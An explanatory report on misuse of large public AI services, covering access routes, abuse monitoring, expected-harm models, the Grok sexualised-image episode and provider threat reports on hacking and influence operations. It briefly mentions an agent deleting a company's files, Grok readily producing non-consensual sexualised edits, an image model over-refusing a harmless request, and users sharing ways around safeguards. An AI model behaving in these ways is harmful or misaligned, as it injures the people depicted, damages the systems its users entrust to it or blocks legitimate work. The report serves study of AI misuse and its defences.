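# Misuse of public AI services at scale: terms of use, red-teaming, abuse monitoring and transparency

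## How public AI services work and who can reach them

A public-facing AI service is an AI model that the general public can use through an app, a website or a programming interface, with little or no vetting. ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI launched in November 2022, is the best known. Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude, Meta AI and xAI's Grok work in much the same way. People use these services to write, program, study and look things up. A small minority use them to defraud or harass people or to break into computers. Because almost anyone can sign up, companies identify these users only after the misuse has started, if at all.

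The company that runs the model, called the provider, can see, limit or end a person's use, so most of the work of preventing misuse falls to it. Its safeguards, meaning any measures that make misuse harder, rarer or easier to stop, depend on the path a request takes, what the provider records along the way, and how much it knows about the person making it.

### How many people use them

OpenAI said at a press briefing in early December 2026 that ChatGPT had about 1.2 billion weekly users and more than 100 million paying subscribers (Faisal, 2026, *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*). Google's parent company, Alphabet, announced in October that the Gemini app had passed one billion monthly users, up from 650 million a year earlier (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*). The best figures for the other large services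 are older or come from outside estimates, which The News in Data collected in *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*.

| Service | Users | Period | Date of figure | Whose count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | about 1.2 billion | weekly | December 2026 | OpenAI |
| Gemini app | over 1 billion | monthly | October 2026 | Alphabet |
| Meta AI | 1 billion | monthly | May 2025 | Meta |
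| Claude | about 245 million | monthly | May 2026 | Sensor Tower (estimate) |
| Grok | 117 million | monthly | March 2026 | SpaceX share-offering filing |

These rows aren't directly comparable. A weekly count is stricter than a monthly one because it leaves out people who used the service that month but not that week. Companies also count generously. The research firm Sensor Tower, applying one method to every app, put Gemini at 662 million monthly users in May 2026, when Google was announcing 900 million. The Grok figure comes with no explanation of how use inside the social network X was counted. Adding the rows together would overstate the total number of users, because many people use more than one service.

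### One request, from the user to the model and back

When someone types a question into a chat app on a phone, the app sends the text and any attached files to the provider's servers. It also sends the earlier messages in the conversation, because the model keeps no memory from one request to the next. The request usually includes an account identifier. As with any internet connection, the provider also receives the time, the type of device, and a network address that gives a rough location. Encryption hides all this from outsiders in transit, but not from the provider, because its model ordinarily needs the text in readable form. The operator of an end-to-end encrypted messenger, by contrast, cannot read the messages it carries.

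On the server, software checks that the account is in good standing and adds the provider's standing instructions to the user's text. Many services then run a classifier, a model that scores how likely a text, image or action is to be harmful. A high score can stop the request there. Otherwise, the main model produces its answer one token (a short piece of text, often part of a word) at a time. It may decline a harmful request because of refusal training, in which the provider trained the model during development to decline examples of such requests. Another classifier may score the answer before the user sees it or while it is appearing on the screen.

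The provider then stores a record. Under the *Additional usage policies* for the Gemini programming interface, Google keeps prompts, any accompanying context and the model's outputs for 55 days. Automated systems scan the traffic for harassment, dangerous content and other violations. If suspicious activity persists, authorised employees may review the flagged material and confirm or correct the automated label. Google does not train models on data it logs to monitor abuse.

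How long a provider stores messages affects what misuse it can detect. One request seldom proves much, and a pattern may show only over weeks. A provider that deleted every message immediately could judge each one only on its own.

The record leaves out everything that happens outside the provider's service. The provider cannot see whether a user mailed a letter the model drafted, or whether they got the other half of a plan from a competitor's chatbot. Agents, which carry out tasks as well as answer questions, narrow this gap a little. Faisal reports that OpenAI's agent Dots follows up on business items and monitors household expenses for its users. At least some of those steps take place where OpenAI can record them.

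### Routes of access

Free chat has the fewest sign-up requirements. An email address or phone number is usually enough, and some services have answered people with no account at all. The provider has a conversation history and a network address, linked to an unverified name. According to OpenAI's figures, about eleven in twelve of ChatGPT's weekly users pay nothing. Providers withhold some capability from free users. Rijo notes that since October 9, 2026, free Gemini accounts have had only the Flash-Lite model and not the stronger Flash and Pro. Google gave no reason for the change, so there is little basis for calling it a safeguard, though it may have some of the same effect.

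A paid account is linked to a payment card or an app-store account, and the company that issued it may have checked the customer's identity. This link is weak evidence of who is using the service, because criminals use stolen cards and the provider may learn only which employer pays for a business subscription. Still, the strongest models are often available only to paying customers (Google offers Gemini 4 Argon to consumers only on paid plans), so providers know somewhat more about the people using their best systems than about other users.

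The programming interface, or API, lets software send requests to the model directly, without the chat app. Whoever signs up receives a key, a secret code that the provider uses to identify and bill the account. Some are hobbyists writing scripts, while others are API customers, meaning businesses or developers who build a product on the provider's model and have users of their own, such as a shop with a help assistant or the maker of a homework app. OpenAI said in the summer of 2026 that its models reached more than two million businesses (CTV News, *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*). Rijo reports that Google's interfaces to its own models were processing nearly 32 billion tokens a minute by October, over four times the level of a year before. At roughly 46 trillion tokens a day, no staff of reviewers could read more than a small fraction of the traffic.

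An API customer stands between the provider and the end user. The end user signs up with the customer, accepts the customer's terms, and may not know whose model produces the answers. The provider sees the text and knows who the customer is, but it often knows nothing about the end user unless the customer passes along an identifier.

This makes enforcement clumsy. Google flags suspicious activity by project, meaning the customer's account. If one of ten thousand people using a homework app asks for help with a crime, suspending the project cuts off the other 9,999 too. That is presumably one reason the first measure on Google's list is to email the customer and ask about the use. Part of the monitoring is also left to the customer, who is usually the only one able to remove a single end user.

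Resale through a cloud company adds another business to the chain. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells access to models from Anthropic and other developers through a product called Bedrock. AWS runs the service, and what the developer can see depends on the contract. As of April 2026, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* described automated classifiers with no human review. AWS did not store inputs or outputs and shared only anonymised metrics with developers, so a developer could learn that something was wrong but could not read the conversations. AWS may check for breaches of the developer's usage policy as well as its own, and it tells customers they can add their own input checks.

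Since June 2026, customers who want Anthropic's strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on Bedrock must agree to send their prompts and outputs to Anthropic, which keeps them for 30 days and allows human review, as InfoQ reported in *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026). With every earlier model on Bedrock, the data had stayed inside AWS. By August, AWS was also describing an arrangement for certain models in which it keeps the data itself for up to 30 days for automated checks and does not pass it to the developer. Some business customers are exempt until the end of 2026. AWS's *Data retention* also lists a mode in which AWS stores nothing and shares nothing. The records kept of the same request may therefore differ greatly depending on the model the customer picked.

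The last route is a chatbot inside a social network or messaging app, such as Meta AI in WhatsApp and Instagram or Grok in X. Users often don't need to open a new account, which helps explain how Meta AI reached a billion monthly users within 20 months of launch. A provider that also owns the network may already know the age of a person's account, their contacts, their public posts and perhaps their earlier violations. Whether it links this information to its chatbot records depends on its policies and on privacy law. These chatbots also carry an added risk, because a user who makes an abusive image on the network can share it there with an existing audience.

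### Vetted access and open-weight models

On all of these routes, people generally get access first and are scrutinized later, whereas vetted access puts the scrutiny first. Rijo reports that when Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon in October 2026, which its chief executive called its strongest frontier model, it at first restricted the model to a group of trusted cyber defenders. Such vetting goes well beyond the identity checks that some ordinary services use, because the provider also looks at what the person wants the model for. But it shuts out many people with good reasons to use the model, and it's hard to see how anyone could do it for a billion users.

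An open-weight model is one whose files anyone can download and run. Requests to a downloaded copy don't pass through the developer's servers, so the developer has no logs to search or accounts to close. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that developers cannot recall such a model after release and that users can remove its safeguards more easily. A company that hosts an open-weight model for others can still monitor its customers, but anyone with the hardware can avoid this by running the model themselves.

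The better open models are, the more they undercut the safeguards on public services. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* puts them 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, depending on the capability, and links powerful open models to many misuse incidents. Someone whom OpenAI or Google bans can therefore switch to an open model roughly comparable to last year's technology. The trouble of setting it up may deter a casual fraudster, but probably not a well-resourced group. The case for monitoring public services rests partly on their models being months ahead of open ones.

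### What counts as misuse

Misuse is the deliberate use of a service to cause harm or to do something the usage policy forbids. The usage policy is the part of the provider's terms that lists forbidden uses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, which cover broad effects such as lost jobs. In malicious use, someone intends to cause harm, whereas in a malfunction the system fails or operates outside its intended parameters, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

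A man who has a chatbot write fake messages from a bank is misusing it. A patient who follows a chatbot's mistaken advice about a dose has suffered an accident. If an agent deletes a company's files while carrying out a harmless instruction, the model has acted badly on its own, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* would also treat as a malfunction. Misuse is slightly broader than malicious use, because a person can knowingly break a usage policy without hurting anyone.

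The definition of misuse is clear enough but hard to apply, because it depends on the user's intention and the provider sees only text. A nurse, a novelist and a poisoner might all use the same words to ask which medicines are dangerous together. This is much of the reason misuse is hard to detect, and it is why providers look at an account's history as well as single messages.

### The safeguards in order of time

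The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a strategy of "defence-in-depth", in which developers combine safeguards in training, deployment and post-deployment monitoring so that the failure of one does less damage.

Users start by signing up and accepting the terms of use, which are their contract with the provider. By then, the provider has trained the model to refuse some requests, built classifiers, and put both through red-teaming, in which people or programs try to make the system fail as an adversary would. Red-teaming continues after release because users keep finding workarounds that the testers missed.

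Abuse monitoring begins once people are using the service. It is the automated and human review of that use to find misuse and act on it. The response depends on how serious the misuse is. Google's list for its programming interface ranges from an email through temporary limits and suspension to permanent closure, which can extend to other Google services. These account-level measures apply to everything the account does, whereas a refusal or a classifier's block stops only one exchange. For more serious cases, Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page describes a team of investigators who review what the person was doing, work out who is behind the activity where the evidence allows, and ban the accounts involved. Anthropic then uses the findings to improve its classifiers and policies, so one case can change what the service blocks later. Occasionally, a provider also reports a user to the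 police.

Public disclosure is the last step. Anthropic shares some findings with governments and other companies, and regularly publishes threat reports on misuse it has found and stopped. Outsiders depend heavily on such reports because the logs are private. The provider chooses which cases to include, unless a law requires more disclosure.

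## How a very large user base multiplies harm

Almost anyone can use a public AI service, so the number of people with harmful aims tends to rise with the number of users. If one person in 100,000 wants to do harm, a service with a billion users has 10,000 of them. A short formula shows how large this effect can be, but several of its assumptions need correcting before it fits a real service.

### Expected harm

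"Expected" has its statistical meaning here: the average result if the same situation came up many times.

*Expected successful misuse = users × share with harmful aims × attempts each × chance of success*

*Expected harm = expected successful misuse × average harm*

The table applies the formula to a public service and to a small group of vetted users. All the numbers are illustrative.

| | Public service | Vetted group |
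|---|---|---|
| Users | 1 billion | 10,000 |
| Share with harmful aims | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| People with harmful aims | 10,000 | 0.1 |
| Attempts each | 20 | 20 |
| Total attempts | 200,000 | 2 |
| Chance of success | 2% | 2% |
| Expected successes | 4,000 | 0.04 |

An expected value of 0.04 means one success for every 25 such groups. In both columns, the safeguards stop 98 of every 100 attempts and the same share of users have harmful aims, so the entire difference comes from the size of the user base. A provider with a very large user base can therefore stop 98% of attempts and still have thousands of successes a year. In practice, vetting should also lower the share of users with harmful aims, so the table probably understates the gap.

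Because the factors multiply, halving any one of them halves the total harm. Closing accounts reduces the number of attempts, and better refusals reduce the chance of success. A bank that reverses a fraudulent transfer reduces the average harm per successful attempt, even though it has no control over the model.

The chance of success in the formula is the chance that an attempt leads to harm, which is usually well below the chance that the model complies. A model may write a convincing letter from a bank, but the fraudster still needs addresses, a victim who believes the letter and an account to receive the money. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, call this sequence the Misuse Chain. Someone gathers the AI and non-AI capabilities they need and carries out the misuse, the harm reaches people by some route, and others respond. In one of their examples, an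 experiment from 2021, two researchers used a drug-discovery program to list more than 40,000 toxic molecules in a few hours on an old laptop. Producing and spreading any of them would have been much harder.

### The search effect

A large user base also gives people more chances to discover a reusable weakness, meaning a way around the safeguards that works again for anyone who knows it. Let *q* be the chance that one attempt finds such a weakness. The chance that the attempt doesn't find one is 1 − *q*, and the chance that *n* independent attempts all fail to is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. So the chance that at least one attempt finds it is:

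*1 − (1 − q)ⁿ*

Suppose *q*, the chance that a single attempt finds the weakness, is one in a million. The vetted group's two attempts would have about a two-in-a-million chance of finding it. The public service's 200,000 attempts would have an 18% chance, and 5 million attempts would have a 99% chance. At 200,000 attempts a month, with unchanged safeguards, the public service would reach 5 million in just over two years.

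The size of the user base is one reason users keep finding workarounds that a provider's own testers missed. If each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of exposing a particular weakness, fifty testers making 1,000 attempts each would have about a 5% chance of finding it before release. Testers are more skilled than most users, which raises their chance per attempt, but that skill has to make up for the far larger number of attempts users make.

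Real attempts aren't independent. Many people try the same well-known trick, so 200,000 attempts may contain only a few thousand different ideas, in which case the formula overstates the risk. But people also build on each other's partial results, which makes later attempts better. The provider can also change its safeguards, and then some of the earlier searching no longer helps.

### Shared weaknesses and rare disasters

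If each of the 200,000 attempts succeeded or failed independently, the number of successes would nearly always fall between about 3,875 and 4,125, and a provider could plan for it as an insurer plans for car accidents. But once someone posts a working method, attempts by people who have never met start to succeed together because they all depend on the same flaw. The successes are then correlated, and the total is no longer steady.

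Suppose that finding a weakness raises the chance of success from 2% to 50% for the next 200,000 attempts. If there is an 18% chance that someone has found one, the expected number of successes rises from 4,000 to about 21,000. The provider would see about 4,000 successes in most periods and about 100,000 in a bad one, so a quiet period is poor evidence that the safeguards are sound. However, a method that thousands of people use is easier to notice than one that a single person keeps secret, and on a service that the provider runs, one fix blocks it for everyone.

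Average harm can mislead in a similar way. Suppose the 4,000 successes are small frauds costing $500 each, or $2 million in total, and that each year there is also a one-in-1,000 chance that somebody uses the service to cause a disaster costing $10 billion. The expected cost of the disaster is $10 million a year, five times that of all the frauds. A provider that set its priorities by counting incidents would still devote nearly all its effort to the frauds.

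Small harms are also easier to put right afterwards. Anderljung and Hazell point to American credit-card law, which lets cardholders dispute unauthorised charges above $50 and so gives banks a reason to invest in security. They see much less hope of limiting the damage or punishing the attacker after a chemical weapons attack, which strengthens the case for restricting the capability itself. But nobody knows the probability of a disaster that has never happened. If it were one in 100,000, the same disaster would have an expected cost of $100,000, and the frauds would matter far more.

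### Benefits grow with users too

So far the calculation leaves out everything useful that people do with the service. Nearly every attempt to stop misuse also gets in the way of some legitimate use, a conflict that Anderljung and Hazell call the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. They compare the two sides with a Value Ratio:

*Value Ratio = (number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a use)*

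The harm from misuse can be divided by the value of legitimate use, and a ratio above 1 means the service does more harm than good. Suppose a service has a billion users, each of whom gets 100 useful answers a year worth ten cents apiece, for a total value of $10 billion. If 4,000 misuses succeed that year and each does $10,000 of harm, the total harm is $40 million and the ratio is 0.004. For a vetted group of 10,000 users with the same rate of misuse, the value is $100,000 and the expected harm is $400, which gives the same ratio. The number of users cancels out, so size alone is not a reason to close a service or restrict everyone on it.

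Whether a safeguard is worthwhile also depends on how well it separates misuse from ordinary use. Anderljung and Hazell multiply the Value Ratio by a Targetedness Ratio, which compares the safeguard's effect on misuse with its effect on ordinary use, counting both how often it affects each and how strongly. (Their verbal definition inverts this ratio, but the formula works.) If the product is above 1, the harm prevented outweighs the lost benefits of ordinary use. With a Value Ratio of 0.004, a filter that blocks half of all misuse must wrongly block less than 0.2% of ordinary use to meet that test. Anderljung and Hazell expected mostly false alarms from the early image filters they discuss, because the filters were so crude. For example, OpenAI's DALL-E 2 refused to draw Joe Biden announcing his campaign in a funny hat.

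The size of the user base matters again when a safeguard has a fixed cost. An investigation team costing $5 million a year that prevented half the harm, without disturbing other users, would save $20 million on the public service but only $200 for the vetted group. Anderljung and Hazell similarly argue that when severe misuse causes large absolute harm, it justifies spending more to design a well-targeted safeguard, even if the model does more good than harm overall. The largest providers therefore have the strongest reason to build expensive safeguards, and they can spread the cost over the most users.

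Less misuse can also make a service more valuable to everyone else, as with email. Researchers at Microsoft and Google estimated that people would see 300 times as much spam if companies had not invested in filtering it.

### Malicious users are neither a fixed share nor all alike

The share of users with harmful aims depends partly on the product, although the formula treats it as a property of the population. An easy, free and entertaining way to do something harmful attracts people who would never have looked for one, while a real chance of getting caught deters some of them. A feature can therefore raise the share without adding users, as happened with Grok.

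Averages also hide the differences between malicious users. Suppose 9,900 of the 10,000 are casual, each making 10 attempts with a 1% chance of success, and the other 100 are skilled, each making 1,000 attempts with a 10% chance. The averages across the whole group are about 20 attempts per person and a 1.1% chance of success. With those averages, the formula gives about 2,200 successes, but the real total is about 11,000, of which the skilled users account for 10,000. When persistence and skill go together, the simple formula gives too low a number, and finding a few accounts does more to reduce misuse than making the model slightly harder for everybody to misuse. The criminal and state-backed groups that providers have documented are more like the skilled users than the casual ones.

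### Marginal risk

Some of the 4,000 successful frauds would have happened without the service, because a fraudster with no chatbot can copy an old letter or pay someone to write one. A service's marginal risk is the harm it adds beyond what people could do with other available tools. Uplift is the same comparison for a single person. If 3,500 of the 4,000 frauds would have gone ahead anyway and done as much damage, the service is responsible for the other 500. If those 3,500 would have deceived fewer victims without the service, it is responsible for the extra victims too.

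People could fake photographs in Photoshop long before AI image models, but Anderljung and Hazell argue that a realistic fake used to take a lot of time and usually reached few people. AI removed most of the labour, and social networks let fakes reach many more people. A fair comparison therefore has to include how many people would have bothered to make a fake without AI, and how many others would have seen it.

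The argument from marginal risk helps prevent undue alarm, but providers can abuse it. If each new model adds 10% to what its predecessor allowed, every release looks minor, yet after ten releases the total is about 2.6 times the starting level. Competition creates a similar problem when, for example, three services offer the same harmful help. Each can correctly say that its own withdrawal would change little, although the withdrawal of all three might change a great deal. Their joint withdrawal would achieve less if open-weight models offered the same help, since nobody can withdraw those models. A sound assessment would compare a new model both with the tools available today and with those available at a fixed date before the technology spread.

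### The Grok images of December 2025 and January 2026

Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, has a public account on X. Users can reply to someone's post and ask Grok to alter the photograph in it, and Grok posts the result publicly. X introduced this feature for editing real photographs on December 29, 2025, according to The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. Many users asked Grok to undress women and children or put them in bikinis.

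Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in the New York Times article *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that interest in Grok surged on December 31, when Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Grok published 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's posts and more than 4.4 million, about 14 times as many, in the nine days from December 31 to January 8. They estimated that at least 1.8 million of the later images were sexualised images of women.

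Growth in the user base can hardly explain that increase. Even if every one of the 311,762 earlier images had been sexualised, 1.8 million would be nearly six times as many, and X's user base did not grow sixfold in nine days. Either a larger share of users made such requests, or those who did made more of them. The requests were already likely to succeed. AI Forensics' *Grok Unleashed*, a study of 50,000 requests and 20,000 images from December 25 to January 1, found that plain requests worked, so users did not need to get around any safeguard. The search effect therefore played little part at this stage.

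AI Forensics also found that 95% of the posts mentioning Grok were replies to other people's posts, and that 83% of the people making requests appeared to be men. The targets included singers, politicians and people with no public role.

Estimates of the sexualised share differ, mainly because the researchers counted different things.

| Study | Images examined | Period | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
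| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 20,000 | 11 days from December 29 | Men, women or children in sexual poses, underwear, swimwear or similar | 65% |
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 | January 1–7 | Sexualised images of women | at least 41% |
| AI Forensics | 20,000 | December 25–January 1 | People in minimal attire | 53% |

The most widely quoted figure, 3 million sexualised images, is an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit. It drew a random sample of 20,000 from the about 4.6 million images that Grok posted during the period. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 of the sampled images, just under 65%, were sexualised. Scaling that share up to all the images gives the nonprofit's full estimate of 3,002,712. The sample also included 101 sexualised images that appeared to show children,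 which scales up to the published estimate of 23,338.

The arithmetic is sound, and with a random sample of this size, sampling error changes the larger estimate by only about 30,000 in either direction. The estimate for children is based on far fewer images, so the true number could plausibly be anywhere between 19,000 and 28,000. Classification errors may matter more. The nonprofit used an AI tool to identify sexualised images, and its definition included ordinary swimwear, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

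The researchers did not assess consent. They looked only at Grok's output, without the original photographs or the requests, so they could not tell whether a picture was an edit of a real photograph, whether the original was already sexualised or whether the person had agreed. Three million is therefore an estimate of sexualised images, and the number made without consent is unknown. The researchers also made no legal finding about the images of children. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) refers to at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, but that figure was a mid-range estimate for a broad category, not a minimum count of images that met a legal definition.

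Some of this harm would have happened without Grok, since tools for making fake nudes already existed and some of its users would surely have found another one. Conger and colleagues compare Grok with Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for such material, which hosted 43,000 sexual videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. A video isn't equivalent to an image, but in nine days Grok produced about 40 times as many sexualised images of women as the forum had videos. It also published them in replies where the victims and their acquaintances were likely to see them. Much of the added harm seems to have come from how easily users could make the images and how publicly they appeared.

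### The company's restrictions

On January 8 (January 9 in some accounts), X limited image creation through the Grok account to paying users. The number of images fell sharply. In terms of the formula, the change reduced the number of users who could make an attempt and linked the remaining users to a payment method, but it did not change the chance of success for those who paid.

On January 14, X went further and said nobody could now use the Grok account to make images of real people in revealing clothing. AFP's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026) adds that X promised to block such images in countries where they are illegal, but did not make clear which ones. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still produced images of people in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The restrictions did not cover Grok's separate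 app or website, where people could still make sexual images in private.

X was slow to remove images that were already public. Engadget reports that 29% of the sexualised images of children in the nonprofit's sample were still on X on January 15, and some images remained accessible through a direct link after X had removed the post.

Five months later, the website's restrictions still had gaps. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that a Wired investigation found dozens of non-consensual sexual images of celebrities and an American politician on Grok.com in June. Guides to getting around the restrictions were circulating openly. The search effect does apply here, because once xAI restricted Grok, people looked for ways around the restrictions and shared them. SpaceX, which now includes xAI, put the legal risks connected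 with Grok at more than €460 million in its share-offering filing.

A small safety team may be part of the explanation. Vergnolle cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users at the end of that year.

### Investigations and the European ban

Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines banned Grok in January. The Philippines ended its ban within about a week, after xAI agreed to change the tool for the local market. California's attorney general opened an investigation into xAI.

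In Britain, the online-safety regulator Ofcom opened a formal investigation into X on January 12. Three days later, Ofcom (2026) welcomed the company's new restrictions but kept the case open. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated on October 14, the case is still open but now concerns only the company's duties to protect people from illegal content, including intimate-image abuse and child sexual abuse material. Ofcom dropped the part about children's access to pornography after X fixed a fault in its age checks that was not directly connected to the Grok reports. The regulator has made no findings and promised another update before the end of the year. If it finds a breach, it can fine the company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and in the most serious cases ask a court to order access to the site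 blocked.

The European Commission is investigating X under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks their services create. Vergnolle, writing on December 3, 2026, treats the case as still undecided. X had filed three annual risk reports by then, and none mentioned Grok. In one, X classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that Grok is either part of X or a related system, so X should have assessed it. If the Commission agrees, platforms will find it harder to leave a built-in chatbot out of their reports.

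The European Union has also changed its AI Act. Since December 2, 2026, the Act has prohibited AI-generated intimate content made without consent and AI-generated child sexual abuse material (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) reproduces the wording, which covers realistic images, video and audio of an identifiable person and requires explicit consent to the particular generation or manipulation. Fines reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

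According to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps* (2026), the agreed text covers apps built to undress people in images and also systems that companies put on the market without reasonable measures to prevent such images. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) lists safe prompt design and abuse detection among the possible safeguards. A company can therefore break the law by marketing a general image model whose protections are too weak, even if nearly all the model's users have harmless aims.

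Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed another rule when it had not yet enforced its existing ones. Enforcement of the new ban is also uncertain. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reported that in late November, 81 members of the European Parliament raised concerns that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework for enforcing it.

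## What documented misuse shows

Most of the malicious users in the last section were hypothetical. Outsiders could count Grok's images because they were public, but for most other misuse the main evidence is the providers' threat reports. Anthropic and OpenAI have each published large ones in 2026, and Anthropic has also analysed a year of accounts banned for hacking as a group.

### A year of hacking accounts

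*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examines 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic found them through its automated safeguards and its investigators. It banned others during that period, but the study includes only those with enough detail to classify.

For each account, the researchers picked out individual actions from a summary of what the person had done and matched them to ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' methods that the American non-profit MITRE maintains. The catalogue groups techniques under 14 tactics, which are an attacker's aims at each stage, such as getting into a network or stealing data. The researchers recorded 13,873 actions, which covered all 14 tactics and 482 techniques.

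Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that 560 of the accounts, or 67.3%, used AI to prepare for attacks, for example by writing malware. Only 54, or 6.5%, used it for lateral movement, which means working deeper into a network after breaking in.

The researchers also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, which measures how worrying a case is rather than how much damage it did. The score adds together how threatening the person seems, how much the model contributed to the harm they asked for, and the observed or potential impact. Because these parts are added rather than multiplied, someone who builds working malware but has no known victim still gets a substantial score.

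The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from about 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. The most common techniques stayed largely the same, and the median account used Claude for 16 techniques in both halves, although use of AI to identify valid accounts inside a network rose 8.9% and use of it for phishing fell 8.6%. The shift between risk categories may exaggerate the change in what people did, because if many scores lie close to a cut-off, a small rise in all of them moves a large share of accounts into a higher category.

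Several of the usual signs of a dangerous attacker predicted risk poorly. The least skilled people used about 16 techniques on average, and the most skilled used about 20. About 80% of the accounts misused Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, but people who used only the chat interface were no less risky.

The highest score, 100, went to a state-sponsored group whose espionage campaign Anthropic had disclosed in November 2025. The group used 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts did. Guru and colleagues attribute its score to the software it had built around Claude, which let the model carry out successive stages of an attack with little human input.

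### Cases from seven areas of harm

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. They fall into seven areas: hacking, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and distillation (training another model on Claude's answers to copy its abilities). Those responsible included suspected state hackers, criminals, spyware companies, state propaganda bodies, and individuals with political motives.

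All but one of the cases involved Claude Haiku, Sonnet or Opus. Anthropic's strongest models, Fable and the Mythos class, appeared only in one distillation case. Anthropic points to extra safeguards that limit what those models will do in cyber work. People also had less time to misuse them, since the conditions for using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 through Amazon's Bedrock date only from June 2026.

In one of the hacking cases, a group that Anthropic links to Russian state espionage targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, including ministries, embassies and drone makers. It stole hundreds of gigabytes of data, including the mailboxes of at least two companies that make drone components. It took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa. People chose each target, while AI did much of the work that followed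 and helped the group recover faster when defenders detected its tools.

Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and threatens to publish it unless paid, stole an API key belonging to one of Anthropic's customers and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. Their requests appeared to come from a legitimate business, which also paid for them. In a separate breach, affiliates took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment-card records. Another affiliate broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers.

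The third operator, working alone from a district in northern Bangladesh, used 29 Claude accounts in turn to produce at least 1,500 headlines and 300 invented news stories supporting the Awami League, a party that lost power in 2024. The stories were meant for livestreams aimed at rural supporters with limited literacy. Matching videos appeared on several channels on Facebook, YouTube and TikTok, but Anthropic found no evidence that they reached a wider audience and no proof that the party was involved.

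### OpenAI's reports and the Breakout Scale

OpenAI's 2026 reports deal mainly with influence operations, which try to sway public opinion while hiding who is behind them. Both companies rate these operations on the Breakout Scale, a six-point measure published by the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. A Category One operation stays on one platform and doesn't spread beyond its own activity. Category Two operations use several platforms but don't reach a real audience. Category Three operations show some signs of a real audience, and in Category Four mainstream news outlets pick up the material. In Category Five, celebrities amplify the message. Category Six operations lead to a policy response or other concrete action, or call for violence.

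OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a user linked to Rybar, a Russian propaganda network, who had ChatGPT write seven posts from a single prompt. OpenAI found six of them on X, each posted by a different account. The most popular had more than 150,000 views and came from an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least popular had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers. Because the same model wrote all the posts at the same time, the accounts' existing audiences probably explain most of the difference in views.

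In June, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) described two groups of accounts that probably originated in China. One blamed data centres for rising electricity bills. The other criticised American tariffs and had links to accounts that falsely claimed ChatGPT users' data had been compromised. OpenAI put the second group in Category One because most of its posts got little or no response. OpenAI depends on data centres and was itself a target, so it had reasons other than the size of the campaigns to publicise them.

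The August report, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), concerns the International Burke Institute, a supposed think tank with a "sovereignty" index that flattered Russia. People in Russia used ChatGPT to write posts promoting it. The articles on its website came from elsewhere, and 34 of the 36 that OpenAI checked were copies of other people's work. OpenAI placed the campaign at the lower end of Category Three.

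OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October, describes the most successful operation, which the company called Dark Clark. It was the first Category Five operation OpenAI had disrupted, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Russian operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) reports that much of the centre's published work was genuine research by local employees, who apparently did not know they were working for Russians.

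The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write internal reports to a superior, though they also used it to make fake leaked documents. The same OpenAI report covers an Iranian operation that invented seven Western journalists and placed nearly 100 articles under their names (The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026)).

| Operation | Company reporting it | Main use of AI | Category |
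|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese posts on tariffs and OpenAI | OpenAI | Social media comments and images | One |
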